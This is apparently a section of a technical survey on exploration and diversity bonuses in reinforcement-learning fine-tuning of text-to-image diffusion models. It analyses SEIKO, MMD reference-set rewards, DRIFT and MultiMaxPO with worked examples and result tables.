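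Nobody appears to have published a method that fine-tunes an image generator with a novelty bonus based on prediction error. Some related rewards have different purposes. *PAST* (2026) rewards distance between the current image and the starting noise to make denoising faster. *Improving Text-to-Image Generation with Intrinsic Self-Confidence Rewards* (2026) adds noise to the model's own images and rewards the model for recovering that noise accurately, which is almost the reverse of rewarding prediction error. *CANDOR* (2026) compared images made for the same prompt and found that this accuracy mostly reflects how simple an image is. A bonus for poor noise recovery would therefore probably favour cluttered images, whether or not they were new.

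### When novelty does not lead to exploration

Viteri and colleagues define exploration by the evidence a policy collects. One policy explores at least as well as another if its records are enough to simulate the other's records to any desired accuracy. By this definition, watching the random display in their alarm example is poor exploration. An agent that inspects the machine can simulate the display because it knows the display's probabilities, but an agent that watches the display cannot simulate the inspection, because the alarm may still ring later however long it has been silent.

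The bonus for rarely seen observations fails there because it measures variety in what the agent sees. In Viteri and colleagues' version, an observation receives a bonus of $1/\sqrt{N+1}$ if it has occurred $N$ times before. The active display keeps producing four different labels, but after an inspection it stays off and shows the same label every time. The long series of varied but useless observations therefore yields a larger total bonus than the one useful observation.

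Rewarding changes in the agent's beliefs comes closer to rewarding evidence, but the result depends on how change is measured. In a second example from Viteri and colleagues, four bits are unknown, which gives 16 equally likely possibilities. One action reveals all four bits at once. Another reveals three of them one after the other and never reveals the fourth. If the bonus is the sum of the absolute changes in the 16 probabilities, the first action receives $15/16+15\times1/16=1.875$. The second receives 1 for each bit, or 3 in total, so the bonus favors the action that reveals less. If the bonus is instead the information gain in bits, the first action receives 4 and the second receives 3.

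Viteri and colleagues prove that total information gain always favours better exploration if the number of possible worlds is finite and the agent initially gives each a positive probability. In the alarm example, which has infinitely many possibilities, an information-gain bonus also leads the agent to inspect, provided the agent sums its rewards over a finite time or discounts later ones.

The linear-feature bonus is closely related to information gain. If the reward really is a weighted sum of the features, with bell-curve uncertainty about the weights and rating noise of variance 1, then one rating of $x$ provides

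$$\tfrac12\log\!\left(1+\phi(x)^\top(\Sigma+\lambda_0 I)^{-1}\phi(x)\right)$$

of information about the weights. This increases with the square root in the bonus formula, so the two rank images in the same order as long as the cap of 1 has no effect. Random network distillation has no such connection to the reward. Its advantage is that it can detect a new kind of image that the reward network's features fail to distinguish from old ones.

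### How SEIKO alternates rating and training

SEIKO starts with a pretrained model and no ratings. Each round $i$ has four steps.

1. The current model $p_{i-1}$ generates images, and people or an evaluator rate them.
2. The trainer adds these ratings to all earlier ones.
3. The trainer refits the reward model $\hat r_i$ and the uncertainty estimate $u_i$ on the whole set.
4. Without any further reward queries, the trainer updates the generator to maximise

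$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim q}[\hat r_i(x)+u_i(x)]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p_{\text{pre}})-\gamma_i\,\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p_{i-1})$$

The weight $\beta$ has the same role as before, and $\gamma_i$ weights a second penalty for moving away from the previous round's model. (Uehara and colleagues call these weights $\alpha$ and $\beta_{i-1}$.) The second penalty limits how much the model can change in a single round, which is useful early on, when the reward model has few ratings to learn from.

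In step 4, the trainer backpropagates the gradient of $\hat r_i+u_i$ through the denoising steps, as DRaFT does with a fixed reward model. It can therefore use the learned reward on thousands of training images between batches of ratings. Policy-gradient methods that query the evaluator directly need a new rating for every training image.

Differentiating the objective as before gives the optimum for round $i$:

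$$p_i(x)\propto \exp\!\left(\frac{\hat r_i(x)+u_i(x)}{\beta+\gamma_i}\right)p_{i-1}(x)^{\gamma_i/(\beta+\gamma_i)}\,p_{\text{pre}}(x)^{\beta/(\beta+\gamma_i)}$$

As with DPOK, the formula is only approximate in practice, because the authors keep the distribution of the starting noise fixed.

Their regret proof sets $\gamma_i=(i-1)\beta$, and the formula then becomes much simpler. In the first round $\gamma_1=0$, so $p_1\propto p_{\text{pre}}\exp(f_1/\beta)$, where $f_i=\hat r_i+u_i$ is the optimistic reward. Suppose that after round $i-1$ the model is the pretrained one, reweighted by the average of $f_1,\dots,f_{i-1}$. Since $\beta+\gamma_i=i\beta$, taking logarithms gives

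$$\log p_i=\frac{f_i}{i\beta}+\frac{i-1}{i}\left(\log p_{\text{pre}}+\frac{1}{(i-1)\beta}\sum_{j<i}f_j\right)+\frac1i\log p_{\text{pre}}+\text{constant}$$

The two multiples of $\log p_{\text{pre}}$ add up to one, and the rewards combine into a single average:

$$p_i(x)\propto p_{\text{pre}}(x)\exp\!\left(\frac1\beta\cdot\frac1i\sum_{j=1}^{i}\bigl[\hat r_j(x)+u_j(x)\bigr]\right)$$

By induction, this holds in every round. The effective KL weight stays at $\beta$, so the reward does not build up across rounds as it does when a trainer keeps replacing the pretrained model in the penalty.

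The running average also makes bonuses outlast the uncertainty that produced them. In the example of A and B with $\beta=0.1$, B's share is 69% after the first round. If 24 ratings then confirm B's score, its bonus falls to 0.1, the same as A's. With only the penalty for leaving the pretrained model, B's share would immediately return to 3.9%. With the running average, it is 23% in round 2, 10% in round 4 and 5.7% in round 10. After four rounds, the number used in the SEIKO experiments, the model therefore still reflects some of the first round's bonuses.

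The appendix to the SEIKO paper lists one fixed KL weight per task rather than this growing schedule. If both weights are fixed, the optimum contains a different average, in which each round counts $\gamma/(\beta+\gamma)$ times as much as the next round.

### Optimism and the regret bound

Regret is the amount by which a learner falls short of a competitor. Uehara and colleagues measure a model $q$ by $J(q)=\mathbb{E}_q[r]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p_{\text{pre}})$, where $r$ is the true reward, between 0 and 1. They prove that, for any distribution $\pi$ over images,

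$$J(\pi)-\frac1K\sum_{i=1}^{K}J(p_i)\;\le\;\frac2K\sum_{i=1}^{K}\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_i}[u_i(x)]$$

The left side is the average shortfall over $K$ rounds, and the right side is twice the average bonus of the images the models make. The theorem holds if, in every round, the bonus is at least as large as the reward model's error, $|\hat r_i(x)-r(x)|\le u_i(x)$, for every image the pretrained model can make.

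Under this condition, the optimistic reward is never lower than the true reward and exceeds it by at most $2u_i(x)$. An overestimate reduces the model's performance only if the model generates the image often, in which case raters will see the image and its bonus will shrink. Each round therefore either produces a model nearly as good as the competitor or yields useful ratings. The schedule for $\gamma_i$ makes the KL terms left over from one round cancel against those of the next.

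For a linear reward with $d$ features, the bound shrinks in proportion to $d/\sqrt K$ over $K$ rounds, apart from logarithmic factors. The theorem assumes one rated image per round and fixed features, whereas SEIKO rates thousands of images per round and, when its features come from the reward network, changes them whenever it retrains the network. Uehara and colleagues say that the guarantee carries over to batches with minor adjustments. Even if each of the 15,360 ratings in the image experiment counted as a round, $\sqrt K$ would be only 124. For a reward between 0 and 1, a bound above 1 is uninformative, so $d$ would have to be well below 124 for the bound to be useful. The bound also applies to the average model over all rounds, not the last one, and does not cover diversity.

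Image C has a predicted score of 0.5 and a true reward of 0.9, so the condition requires a bonus of at least 0.4. The earlier bonus of 0.5 was enough, because the model made C about once in 470 images, or about twice in a batch of 1,024. A bonus of 0.2 is too small. It gives C an optimistic reward of 0.7, no higher than A's, and the model then makes C only about once in 9,400 images. Most batches of 1,024 contain no C, so training may settle on A even though every prediction for A is correct.

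A trainer cannot check the condition directly, because that would require knowing the true reward of unrated images. For linear models, Uehara and colleagues derive a value of $C$ that satisfies the condition with high probability. For ensembles of neural networks, they use the bootstrap as a practical estimate, but the maximum of four predictions can lie below the true reward.

### What the 2024 experiments found

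In the image experiment, Uehara and colleagues fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 on prompts naming animals and tested it on six animals that were not in the training prompts, including a snail and an octopus. The LAION aesthetic predictor supplied the ratings in place of people. SEIKO had to learn these ratings from 1,024 queries in the first round, then 2,048, 4,096 and 8,192 in the following rounds.

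The "non-adaptive" baseline uses its whole budget on images from the pretrained model, fits a reward model once and fine-tunes on it. "Greedy" follows SEIKO's rounds without the bonus or the KL terms. Online PPO, a policy-gradient method that limits the size of each update, queries the predictor directly and has a KL penalty. Guidance does not change the generator's weights and uses a learned reward to steer each denoising run.

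| Method | Mean aesthetic score |
|---|---|
| SEIKO, linear-feature bonus | 8.17 |
| SEIKO, bootstrap | 7.77 |
| Non-adaptive | 7.22 |
| Greedy | 6.24 |
| Online PPO | 6.13 |
| Guidance | 5.78 |

SEIKO clearly makes better use of a fixed number of queries than these baselines. The bonus may have contributed little to this, because the greedy baseline removes both the bonus and the KL terms. Neither the main text nor the appendices include a run that keeps the KL terms and sets $u$ to zero. In language-model experiments, Li and colleagues compared several exploration bonuses within the same three-round training algorithm, so differences in the results could be attributed to the bonuses.

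The greedy method's low score suggests that the KL terms mattered. The method collects new ratings in every round, yet it ends almost a point below the non-adaptive method, which never rates its fine-tuned images. Extra ratings should not make a reward model worse. A likely explanation is that, with no penalty, the generator exploited errors in a reward model trained on only 1,024 ratings and drifted away from natural images. Later ratings would then have gone to images of little use.

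The size of the linear bonus also supports this. For the image task, the appendix lists $C=0.01$ and $\lambda_0=0.001$. If the code follows the formula in the paper, no image can get a bonus above 0.01 points, while SEIKO's lead over greedy is 1.93 points. This $C$ is also smaller than the proof for linear models requires, which is at least $B\sqrt{\lambda_0}$, where $B$ limits the length of both the feature vector and the weight vector. A linear model that outputs a score of 8 needs $B\ge 2.8$, so $C$ would have to be at least 0.09 even if the ratings contained no noise. The bootstrap version has no such cap, so its bonus could have been much larger.

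Some of the advantage over PPO must come from the learned reward. The non-adaptive method uses neither a bonus nor new ratings, yet it beats PPO by 1.09 points, more than half of the linear version's lead.

The paper reports diversity for protein and molecule generators, but not for image generators. Uehara and colleagues fine-tuned both ten times with each method. The protein task was to generate variants of a fluorescent protein with 237 amino acids, scored by predicted brightness, using 2,000 queries. Diversity in this task is the average number of single-letter edits needed to turn one generated sequence into another. The molecule task was to generate molecules with a high drug-likeness score, using 10,000 queries, and diversity is one minus a standard measure of chemical similarity.

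| Method | Protein score | Protein diversity | Molecule score | Molecule diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEIKO, linear-feature bonus | 3.84 | 2.6 | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| SEIKO, bootstrap | 3.87 | 2.2 | 0.88 | 0.83 |
| Non-adaptive | 3.66 | 2.5 | 0.82 | 0.85 |
| Greedy | 3.62 | 2.4 | 0.72 | 0.74 |
| Online PPO | 3.63 | 2.5 | 0.76 | 0.85 |
| Guidance | 3.62 | 2.7 | 0.73 | 0.88 |

The linear version scores higher than every baseline in both tasks without a clear loss of diversity. The bootstrap version scores highest but produces the least varied proteins of all six methods. Results from training with an uncertainty bonus can therefore be more or less varied than those from greedy training, as the theory allows. Uehara and colleagues say that diversity was not necessarily their aim and that they report it because biologists usually do.

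### Later work on SEIKO

At least two later papers build on SEIKO. Zhao, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Sample and Computationally Efficient Continuous-Time Reinforcement Learning with General Function Approximation*, aim to make it more efficient. In their theory, the learner is also optimistic but uses no explicit bonus. Instead, it considers all reward functions that fit the ratings almost as well as the best one, and assumes the one that allows the highest achievable reward. They prove that the learner can wait to update its policy until its current model no longer fits the data, so the number of updates grows only with the logarithm of the number of measurements.

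Zhao and colleagues' version of SEIKO takes four measurements from each denoising run instead of one, at random steps weighted heavily toward the end. About 83% of the draws fall on the finished image. With 19,200 measurements and five repetitions, it reached an aesthetic score similar to SEIKO's in about half the training time. Eight model updates gave almost the same score as four, but two gave a markedly lower score. This supports SEIKO's choice of four rounds with growing batches. Because they compared scores and training times, their experiment does not show what the bonus contributes or how varied the images were.

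In *Diffusion Fine-Tuning via Reparameterized Policy Gradient of the Soft Q-Function*, Kang, Lee and colleagues (2025) repeated the image experiment three times per method, with the same four batches of queries and six test animals. They also measured ImageReward, which takes the prompt into account, and supplied the missing diversity figures by measuring the mean DreamSim distance between images. Their method, SQDF, used the same two kinds of bonus as SEIKO.

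| Method | Aesthetic score | ImageReward | DreamSim distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO with KL penalty, no bonus | 6.63 | −1.35 | 0.44 |
| SEIKO, linear-feature bonus | 7.49 | −1.08 | 0.32 |
| SEIKO, bootstrap | 7.80 | −1.69 | 0.24 |
| SQDF, linear-feature bonus | 7.87 | 1.10 | 0.54 |
| SQDF, bootstrap | 7.87 | 1.14 | 0.53 |

For comparison, the pretrained model has an aesthetic score of 5.46, an ImageReward score of 0.93 and a DreamSim distance of 0.75 on a similar set of animal prompts. SEIKO raised the aesthetic score as intended, but its images no longer matched their prompts well and had lost more than half of their variety. The bootstrap version's aesthetic score is almost the same as in 2024, while the linear version's is 0.68 points below its original 8.17. The linear version's diversity averaged 0.32 over the three runs, with a standard deviation of 0.24, so its apparent advantage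 over the bootstrap version is unreliable.

SEIKO's images became alike with either bonus, while SQDF's stayed much more varied with the same bonuses. The difference must lie in how the two methods train, and the KL penalty may be the cause. Kang and colleagues set its weight to 1 for SQDF and 0.01 for SEIKO, a value they took from the published code. The 2024 appendix lists a weight of 1 for SEIKO's image task, so the retest may have used a weaker penalty than the original experiment.

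The other candidate is how SQDF uses the reward. At a randomly chosen denoising step, it predicts the finished image with a consistency model, a network that removes all remaining noise at once, then scores the prediction and carries the gradient back through that single step. The score has less weight at earlier steps. At the first of 50 steps, its weight is $0.9^{49}$, or about 0.6%, while the KL penalty keeps its full weight, so the reward has little influence on the early steps that determine an image's composition. When Kang and colleagues removed this discount in a separate experiment with a known reward, the aesthetic score eventually rose higher, but prompt alignment and diversity fell sharply. They did not run either method without its bonus.

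## Paying images for differing from one another

SEIKO computes each image's bonus independently of the other images in the batch. To reward variety directly, a trainer must first decide what makes one set of images better than another, then score each image as a member of its set.

### Matching a reference set

Miao, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Training Diffusion Models Towards Diverse Image Generation with Reinforcement Learning*, use example pictures to define the variety they want. They were concerned with bias. Given the prompt "a photo of a programmer", Stable Diffusion produced almost only men. For each prompt or category they choose a small reference set, such as about 50 training photographs of one ImageNet class, or portraits balanced between people with and without glasses. The reward measures how well a set of generated images $x_1,\dots,x_M$ matches the reference images $y_1,\dots,y_N$:

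$$R=-\operatorname*{mean}_{i\neq j}K(x_i,x_j)-\operatorname*{mean}_{i\neq j}K(y_i,y_j)+2\operatorname*{mean}_{i,j}K(x_i,y_j)$$

Here $K$ is the similarity between two images' features, which come from an image-recognition network. The first term penalises generated images for resembling each other, and the last rewards them for resembling the references. The middle term does not depend on the generator. $R$ is the negative of an estimate of the squared maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), a standard measure of the difference between two distributions.

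For images A and B from the earlier sections, let $K=1$ for two copies of the same image and $K=0$ for one of each. If B makes up a share $q$ of the generated images and $\rho$ of the references, the expected reward is $-2(q-\rho)^2$, which is highest at $q=\rho$. Static would lower the reward because it resembles none of the references. Miao and colleagues train on this reward alone. If a trainer added this reward, with weight $\lambda$, to the preference rewards of 0.6 for A and 0.5 for B, with no KL penalty, the optimum would be $q=\rho-0.1/(4\lambda)$, or zero if that is negative. If half the references are B and $\lambda=0.5$, B would make up 45% of the generated images.

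A single score for the whole set reveals little about which images helped. Miao and colleagues therefore give each image the set's reward minus the reward of the set without that image. In the set A, A, B with balanced references, each A receives −1/3 and B receives +2/3, so training makes B more common. Adding the second A lowers the reward, contrary to the paper's claim that adding an image never does. The method does not need this claim to hold, because the negative credit discourages duplicates.

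The researchers first used the reward without any training, picking the five images with the highest MMD reward from each group of ten images of an ImageNet class. Recall, measured against real pictures in this test, was 47.7%, compared with 40.2% for random picks. Precision, a measure of realism, fell from 85.8% to 83.3%. They then fine-tuned a generator on the reward and reported that recall rose from 36.2% to 47.7%. The size of this second gain is doubtful because the paper lists the same recalls in both experiments, 47.66% for MMD and 45.31% for another version of the reward, which suggests a copying error.

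The method requires someone to collect suitable pictures for every kind of prompt. This is feasible for a few occupations or object classes, but not for a generator that must handle arbitrary text.

### Distance within the group

DRIFT, the method that Liu and colleagues propose in *Beyond the Dirac Delta*, needs no reference pictures. GRPO already makes a group of $G$ images for each prompt, and DRIFT gives each image a bonus for its average distance from the others:

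$$d_i=\frac{1}{G-1}\sum_{j\neq i}\lVert E(x_i)-E(x_j)\rVert^2$$

The function $E$ uses DreamSim to turn an image into a list of numbers. Groups contain 8 images for Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 24 for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium.

To see what such a bonus optimises, let A and B be at distance 1 and copies of the same image at distance 0, and ignore the KL penalty. If B has share $q$, two random images differ with probability $2q(1-q)$, which is also their mean distance. A trainer who rewards the whole set maximises

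$$0.6-0.1q+2\lambda q(1-q)$$

The derivative is $-0.1+2\lambda(1-2q)$, and setting it to zero gives

$$q=\frac12-\frac{0.1}{4\lambda}$$

or zero if this is negative. This is the same optimum as with MMD and balanced references.

DRIFT rewards each image separately. A copy of A has an expected distance of $q$ from another image in its group, and a copy of B has $1-q$. Training makes B more common as long as B's total reward is higher than A's, so it settles where the totals are equal:

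$$0.6+\lambda q=0.5+\lambda(1-q)\quad\Rightarrow\quad q=\frac12-\frac{0.1}{2\lambda}$$

| λ | B's share, rewarding the whole set | B's share, rewarding images separately |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0% | 0% |
| 0.1 | 25% | 0% |
| 0.2 | 37.5% | 25% |
| 0.5 | 45% | 40% |
| 1 | 47.5% | 45% |

The shares differ because an unusual image increases both its own distance from the others and their distance from it. A reward for the whole set includes both effects, while DRIFT's bonus includes only the image's own distance. Distance is symmetric, so the two effects are equal, and DRIFT credits each image with half of its contribution. Separate bonuses with weight $\lambda$ therefore have the same optimum as a reward for the whole set with weight $\lambda/2$, and doubling $\lambda$ corrects the difference. The leave-one-out credit that Miao and colleagues use already includes each image's full contribution.

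B never gets more than half of the images, however large $\lambda$ is, whereas with a fixed uncertainty bonus a large $\lambda$ made B replace A. A distance bonus also keeps working when the KL penalty is weak. With $\lambda=0.5$ and separate bonuses, B gets 28% at $\beta=0.1$ and 37% at $\beta=0.02$, and its share approaches 40% as $\beta$ goes to zero. B's bonus shrinks as B becomes more common, so neither image can replace the other. An entropy bonus shrinks in a similar way, but it also rewards a model for spreading its output over near-copies of one photograph. Near-copies add almost nothing to a distance bonus because the distance between them is almost zero.

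However, distance does not measure quality. Let D be the garbled picture from before, with a reward of 0.1. If D is at distance 1 from both A and B, separate bonuses bring it into the optimal mixture once $\lambda$ exceeds 0.9. If D is at distance 2 from both, $\lambda=0.3$ is enough.

Squaring the distance also favours extremes. An image's mean squared distance from the rest of its group equals its squared distance from the group's average embedding plus a term that is the same for every image, all multiplied by $G/(G-1)$. DRIFT's bonus therefore ranks images by their distance from that average. Suppose three equally good kinds of picture have embeddings at 0, 0.5 and 1 on a line. With a third of the images at each position, the mean squared distance is 0.33. With half at each end and none in the middle, it is 0.5, so the bonus would eliminate the middle kind. DreamSim embeddings have many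 dimensions, so such a neat line is unlikely, but a picture that blends two common styles could still be at a disadvantage.

### Covering a list of kinds

Onoda and colleagues define variety by a list of the kinds of picture, or modes, that a set should contain. A fixed scoring rule gives each image a score $r_d(x)$ between 0 and 1 for every mode $d$. Their method, MultiMaxPO, scores a set $S$ of $k$ images by taking the best score for each mode and adding these up with weights $w_d$:

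$$G_k(S)=\sum_{d=1}^{D}w_d\max_{x\in S}r_d(x)$$

Objectives that use the best of $K$ scores are called max@K. If the modes are colours and the set already contains a bright red picture, a second one adds little, while the first blue picture adds a lot. This requires the trainer to take the maximum for each colour before adding across colours. If it added up each image's scores first, and every image's scores summed to one, all sets would score the same under equal weights.

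Suppose each image belongs to exactly one mode and the model makes mode $d$ with probability $q_d$. At least one of $k$ images then shows this mode with probability $1-(1-q_d)^k$, so

$$\mathbb{E}[G_k]=\sum_d w_d\left[1-(1-q_d)^k\right]$$

Onoda and colleagues prove that with equal weights, $k>1$ and no KL penalty, a generator maximizes the objective only by producing every mode equally often. With $k=1$ the objective is constant, so it has no effect on variety.

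If A and B are the two modes, with $w_d=1$ and $k=2$, the expression equals $1+2q(1-q)$. This is the mean pairwise distance plus a constant, so adding the preference reward to it gives the same optimum as rewarding distance over the whole set. A larger $k$ puts more emphasis on having at least one example of each mode. At a weight of $\lambda=0.05$, B's share of the images is zero at $k=2$ and 18% at $k=8$. At $\lambda=0.2$, its share is higher at $k=2$ (37.5%) than at $k=8$ (33%), because eight images are then already likely to include a B.

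The formula also connects variety with uncertainty about the reward. Onoda and colleagues describe it as a special case of ReMax, an earlier objective that scores the best of several attempts under a randomly drawn reward function. Suppose 60% of users want A, 40% want B, and each user sees two images and needs only one good one. With $w_A=0.6$ and $w_B=0.4$, the optimal policy makes B 40% of the time. If each user saw only one image, the optimal policy would always make A. Uncertainty about which user is asking doesn't shrink with more ratings, unlike the uncertainty that SEIKO's bonus targets, and a varied set is the best response to it.

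Like Miao and colleagues, Onoda and colleagues base each image's credit on what the set would lose without it. For a given mode, only the best image receives credit, equal to its lead over the runner-up. If three images score 0.8, 0.5 and 0.1 for the mode "red", the first gets 0.3 and the others get nothing. In practice, the method generates 16 images per prompt and averages these comparisons over many smaller subsets. It then subtracts a baseline, so an image that repeats a well-covered mode can receive negative credit.

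In a simulation with nine modes, MultiMaxPO raised the rarest mode's share from 1% to 11%, an equal share. In a test on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, the modes were seven colour categories computed from the pixels. Onoda and colleagues averaged the best score for each colour over batches of 12 images. This average was 0.236 for the pretrained model, 0.227 after GRPO with the same scores applied to single images, and 0.370 after MultiMaxPO.

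They then used five categories of perceived race as modes and tested with prompts that named occupations. A score of 1 means that all categories are equally frequent over the whole test. According to a classifier not used in training, MultiMaxPO raised this score from 0.494 to 0.771, compared with 0.561 for a GRPO variant that favours images from less frequent categories. PickScore rose slightly, from 0.784 to 0.793. But only 19% of the 16-image batches contained all five categories, compared with 9% for the pretrained model and 86% for a perfectly even generator. Much of the balance therefore came from differences between prompts rather than variety among the images for each prompt.

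MultiMaxPO rewards D only if some mode's scoring rule wrongly rates it as a good example. However, the trainer has to list the modes in advance and find a way to score each one. Onoda and colleagues also note that the method can only reward modes that the generator already produces.

### Why DRIFT's bonus changes the optimal policy

The theorem by Liu and colleagues that their bonus leaves the optimal policy unchanged contradicts the calculation above, in which the bonus raises B's optimal share from zero to 40% at $\lambda=0.5$. With a discount factor $\gamma$, the potential-based shaping behind this theorem gives the learner a reward of

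$$F(s,s')=\gamma\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$$

for moving from state $s$ to state $s'$, where $\Phi$ is the potential. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved that such rewards preserve the optimal policy. They also showed that any other kind of added reward can change it, unless one assumes something more about the problem.

With discounting, the potentials still cancel over a run of $T$ steps, except at the two ends:

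$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t\left[\gamma\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)\right]=\gamma^T\Phi(s_T)-\Phi(s_0)$$

In DRIFT, $s_0$ is the starting noise, $s_T$ is the finished image and $\Phi$ is the distance bonus $d$. Liu and colleagues set the potential of the noise to zero, which leaves a total of $\gamma^T d(x_0)$. They consider this an advantage because the method never has to measure distances between half-denoised images.

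But this remaining term breaks the guarantee. Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, derives the same sum and points out that the initial potential is harmless because the learner cannot change it. The final potential depends on the learner's actions, so it can change which policy is best. In Grześ's example, one end state has a reward of 100 and a potential of 10, while another has a reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000. With any discount factor above 10/99, shaping makes the learner prefer the end state with zero reward. The potential must therefore be zero wherever a run can end or, without discounting, the same constant at every end state.

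Liu and colleagues cite Müller and Kudenko (2025), whose *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* states the same requirement and extends it to runs that stop after a fixed number of steps, as denoising always does. Each step normally subtracts the potential that the previous step added, but no step comes after the finished image to subtract its potential.

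The proof in the DRIFT paper fails at the last denoising step. It subtracts $\lambda d(s)$ from the value of every action in state $s$. The new values must then satisfy the Bellman equation, which sets an action's value equal to its immediate reward plus the discounted value of the best next action. At the last step, they do so only if the value after the finished image is $-\lambda d(x_0)$. That value is zero because the run is over, so the bonus stays in the total.

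In the earlier counterexample, with final potentials of 0.1 for A and 0.5 for B, B becomes the better image whenever $\lambda\gamma^T$ exceeds 0.25. Similarly, in games with several agents, a bad end state with a large enough potential can become a new equilibrium. The theorem also treats $d$ as a function of one image's state, but $d$ depends on the rest of the group too. This dependence alone does not necessarily break the guarantee, since Grześ notes that a potential may change during learning under mild conditions.

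Setting the final potential to zero would restore the theorem but remove the bonus, because GRPO uses only the total reward of each denoising run, and that total would then contain no diversity term. DRIFT's bonus can make the optimal policy more varied only because it changes that policy. If $\lambda$ is large enough, the optimal policy does not collapse onto one image as $\beta$ goes to zero. Liu and colleagues write that it still does, which would follow if their theorem held for this bonus.

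### Keeping distance from outweighing the preference reward

Liu and colleagues add two safeguards against images that gain more from distance than they lose in preference reward, although the theorem would make these safeguards unnecessary. First, DRIFT clips the bonus to between 0 and $\sigma$, with $\sigma=1$ in the main experiments. If the garbled picture D is at distance 2 from A and B, clipping halves its bonus, and $\lambda$ must again exceed 0.9 before D enters the optimal mixture.

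The second safeguard concerns scale. DRIFT normalises the preference rewards and the bonuses separately within each group and combines the resulting advantages:

$$\tilde A_i=\frac{r_i-\mathrm{mean}(r)}{\mathrm{std}(r)}+\lambda\,\frac{d_i-\mathrm{mean}(d)}{\mathrm{std}(d)}$$

The table compares the two ways of combining rewards and bonuses at $\lambda=0.3$ for an example group of four images. Their rewards are 0.60, 0.62, 0.58 and 0.60, and their bonuses are 0.1, 0.5, 0.9 and 0.5. The bonuses are measured from a common baseline, since only their differences affect the advantages.

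| Image | Reward | Bonus | Advantage from normalising the sum | Advantage from normalising separately |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.1 | −1.52 | −0.42 |
| 2 | 0.62 | 0.5 | +0.25 | +1.41 |
| 3 | 0.58 | 0.9 | +1.27 | −0.99 |
| 4 | 0.60 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |

If the trainer adds the bonuses to the rewards before normalising, image 3 gets the largest advantage despite having the lowest reward, because the bonuses in this group vary 20 times as much as the rewards. Normalising them separately gives both the same spread before applying $\lambda$. Image 2 then gets the largest advantage, and training makes image 3 less likely. With separate normalisation, image 2 ranks above image 3 for any $\lambda$ below 2, compared with only those below 0.1 if the trainer adds the raw numbers.

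Liu and colleagues observe that the size of the preference reward varies considerably between training stages and reward models, while distances within a group stay on a stable scale. Normalising the two separately avoids having to keep adjusting $\lambda$.

However, separate normalisation means that the method no longer maximises one fixed objective. In the group of four, it has the same effect as adding the raw bonus with a weight of 0.015, but in a group whose rewards varied ten times as much, the weight would be 0.15. The theorem assumes a constant weight, so it would not cover this version even if the final potential were zero.

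In the two-image example, normalising the reward and bonus separately can stop the bonus from preserving B. In the earlier group of nine As and one B, the normalised rewards were +0.33 for A and −3 for B. The normalised bonuses are the opposite, −0.33 and +3. At $\lambda=0.5$ the combined advantage of B is −1.5, so the bonus halves the push against B but does not reverse it. The same happens in any group where B is the minority. Without a KL penalty, B would therefore disappear for any $\lambda$ below 1, whereas adding the raw rewards and bonuses at $\lambda=0.5$ would have kept it at 40%.

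This case is extreme because every copy of A has the same reward. Real images of one kind vary in quality, which increases the spread of the rewards. If scores within each kind had a standard deviation of 0.2, the average gap of 0.1 between A and B would be about 0.5 after normalisation. The bonus gap, after multiplication by $\lambda=0.5$, would be about 1.7 in B's favour. DRIFT therefore protects a rare kind of picture best when the gap between its average reward and the common kind's is small compared with the variation within each kind.

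### What the ablations found

Liu and colleagues varied $\lambda$ and $\sigma$ while fine-tuning on a preference reward. A very small $\lambda$ preserved too little diversity, and a very large one kept the preference reward from converging. They chose 0.5 for Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 0.6 for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. One would expect the failure at large $\lambda$ if the bonus changes the optimum, although a bonus that only slowed learning could look similar.

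Diversity fell quickly when the cap was too small. The mean squared DreamSim distance between the pretrained model's images is about 0.75 for Stable Diffusion 1.5, so a cap of 0.3 would give almost every image the same bonus at the start of training, and the bonus could not favour one image over another. Later, when few images still reach the cap, normalisation magnifies the small remaining differences and adds noise to training. A cap of 1 gave more stable training than a cap of 2. The cap affected stability more than the final result.

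DRIFT combines the bonus with two changes to how it generates training images. It adds random noise to the prompt's embedding, mostly in the early denoising steps. It also generates twice as many images as it needs and trains on the half that lie closest together. Discarding the most unusual images can help diversity. In the two-image example, if a pool of 16 images contains two copies of B, DRIFT selects eight copies of A and the update does nothing, whereas ordinary GRPO would have made B less likely.

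To separate the effects of the three parts, Liu and colleagues fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 on PickScore with every combination of them. The table lists relative gains over plain GRPO, with diversity compared at about the same reward and reward compared at about the same diversity.

| Parts in use | DreamSim distance | Recall | Vendi score | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt noise | +8.5% | +5.4% | +2.9% | +11.1% |
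| Image selection | +24.2% | +7.3% | +7.8% | +45.8% |
| Distance bonus | +49.8% | +49.3% | +21.7% | +55.0% |
| Prompt noise and selection | +30.4% | +26.7% | +12.7% | +40.0% |
| Prompt noise and bonus | +59.9% | +26.5% | +17.5% | +81.2% |
| Selection and bonus | +65.2% | +49.0% | +27.6% | +79.8% |
| All three | +83.5% | +49.6% | +31.3% | +127.0% |

The distance bonus has the largest effect of any single part on all four measures. This is stronger evidence for an exploration bonus than the SEIKO experiments provide, because runs with and without the bonus can be compared. The gain in DreamSim distance is partly expected, since the bonus directly rewards that distance. But the bonus also improves recall and the Vendi score, which were not part of the training reward. The other two parts add almost nothing to its gain in recall, and combining the bonus with prompt noise gives lower recall and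 a lower Vendi score than the bonus alone. The comparison has no error bars, so some of the smaller differences may be due to chance.

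## Coordinating exploration with the preference reward

The DRIFT experiments showed that a bonus weight can be too small or too large. Choosing it is difficult partly because the same network has to generate unfamiliar images during training, many of them poor, so that training can find better ones, and then has to reproduce the images that scored well once training ends.

A constant bonus weight suits only part of this process. For example, an uncertainty bonus for image C is useful only until people have rated C. The weight of the KL penalty raises the same problem. *Finite Difference Flow Optimization for RL Post-Training of Text-to-Image Models* (2026), which proposes a faster replacement for Flow-GRPO, leaves the penalty out of its main experiments and calls the best way to retain variation an open problem. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AEGPO*, object more generally that GRPO methods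 treat every prompt and every denoising step alike.

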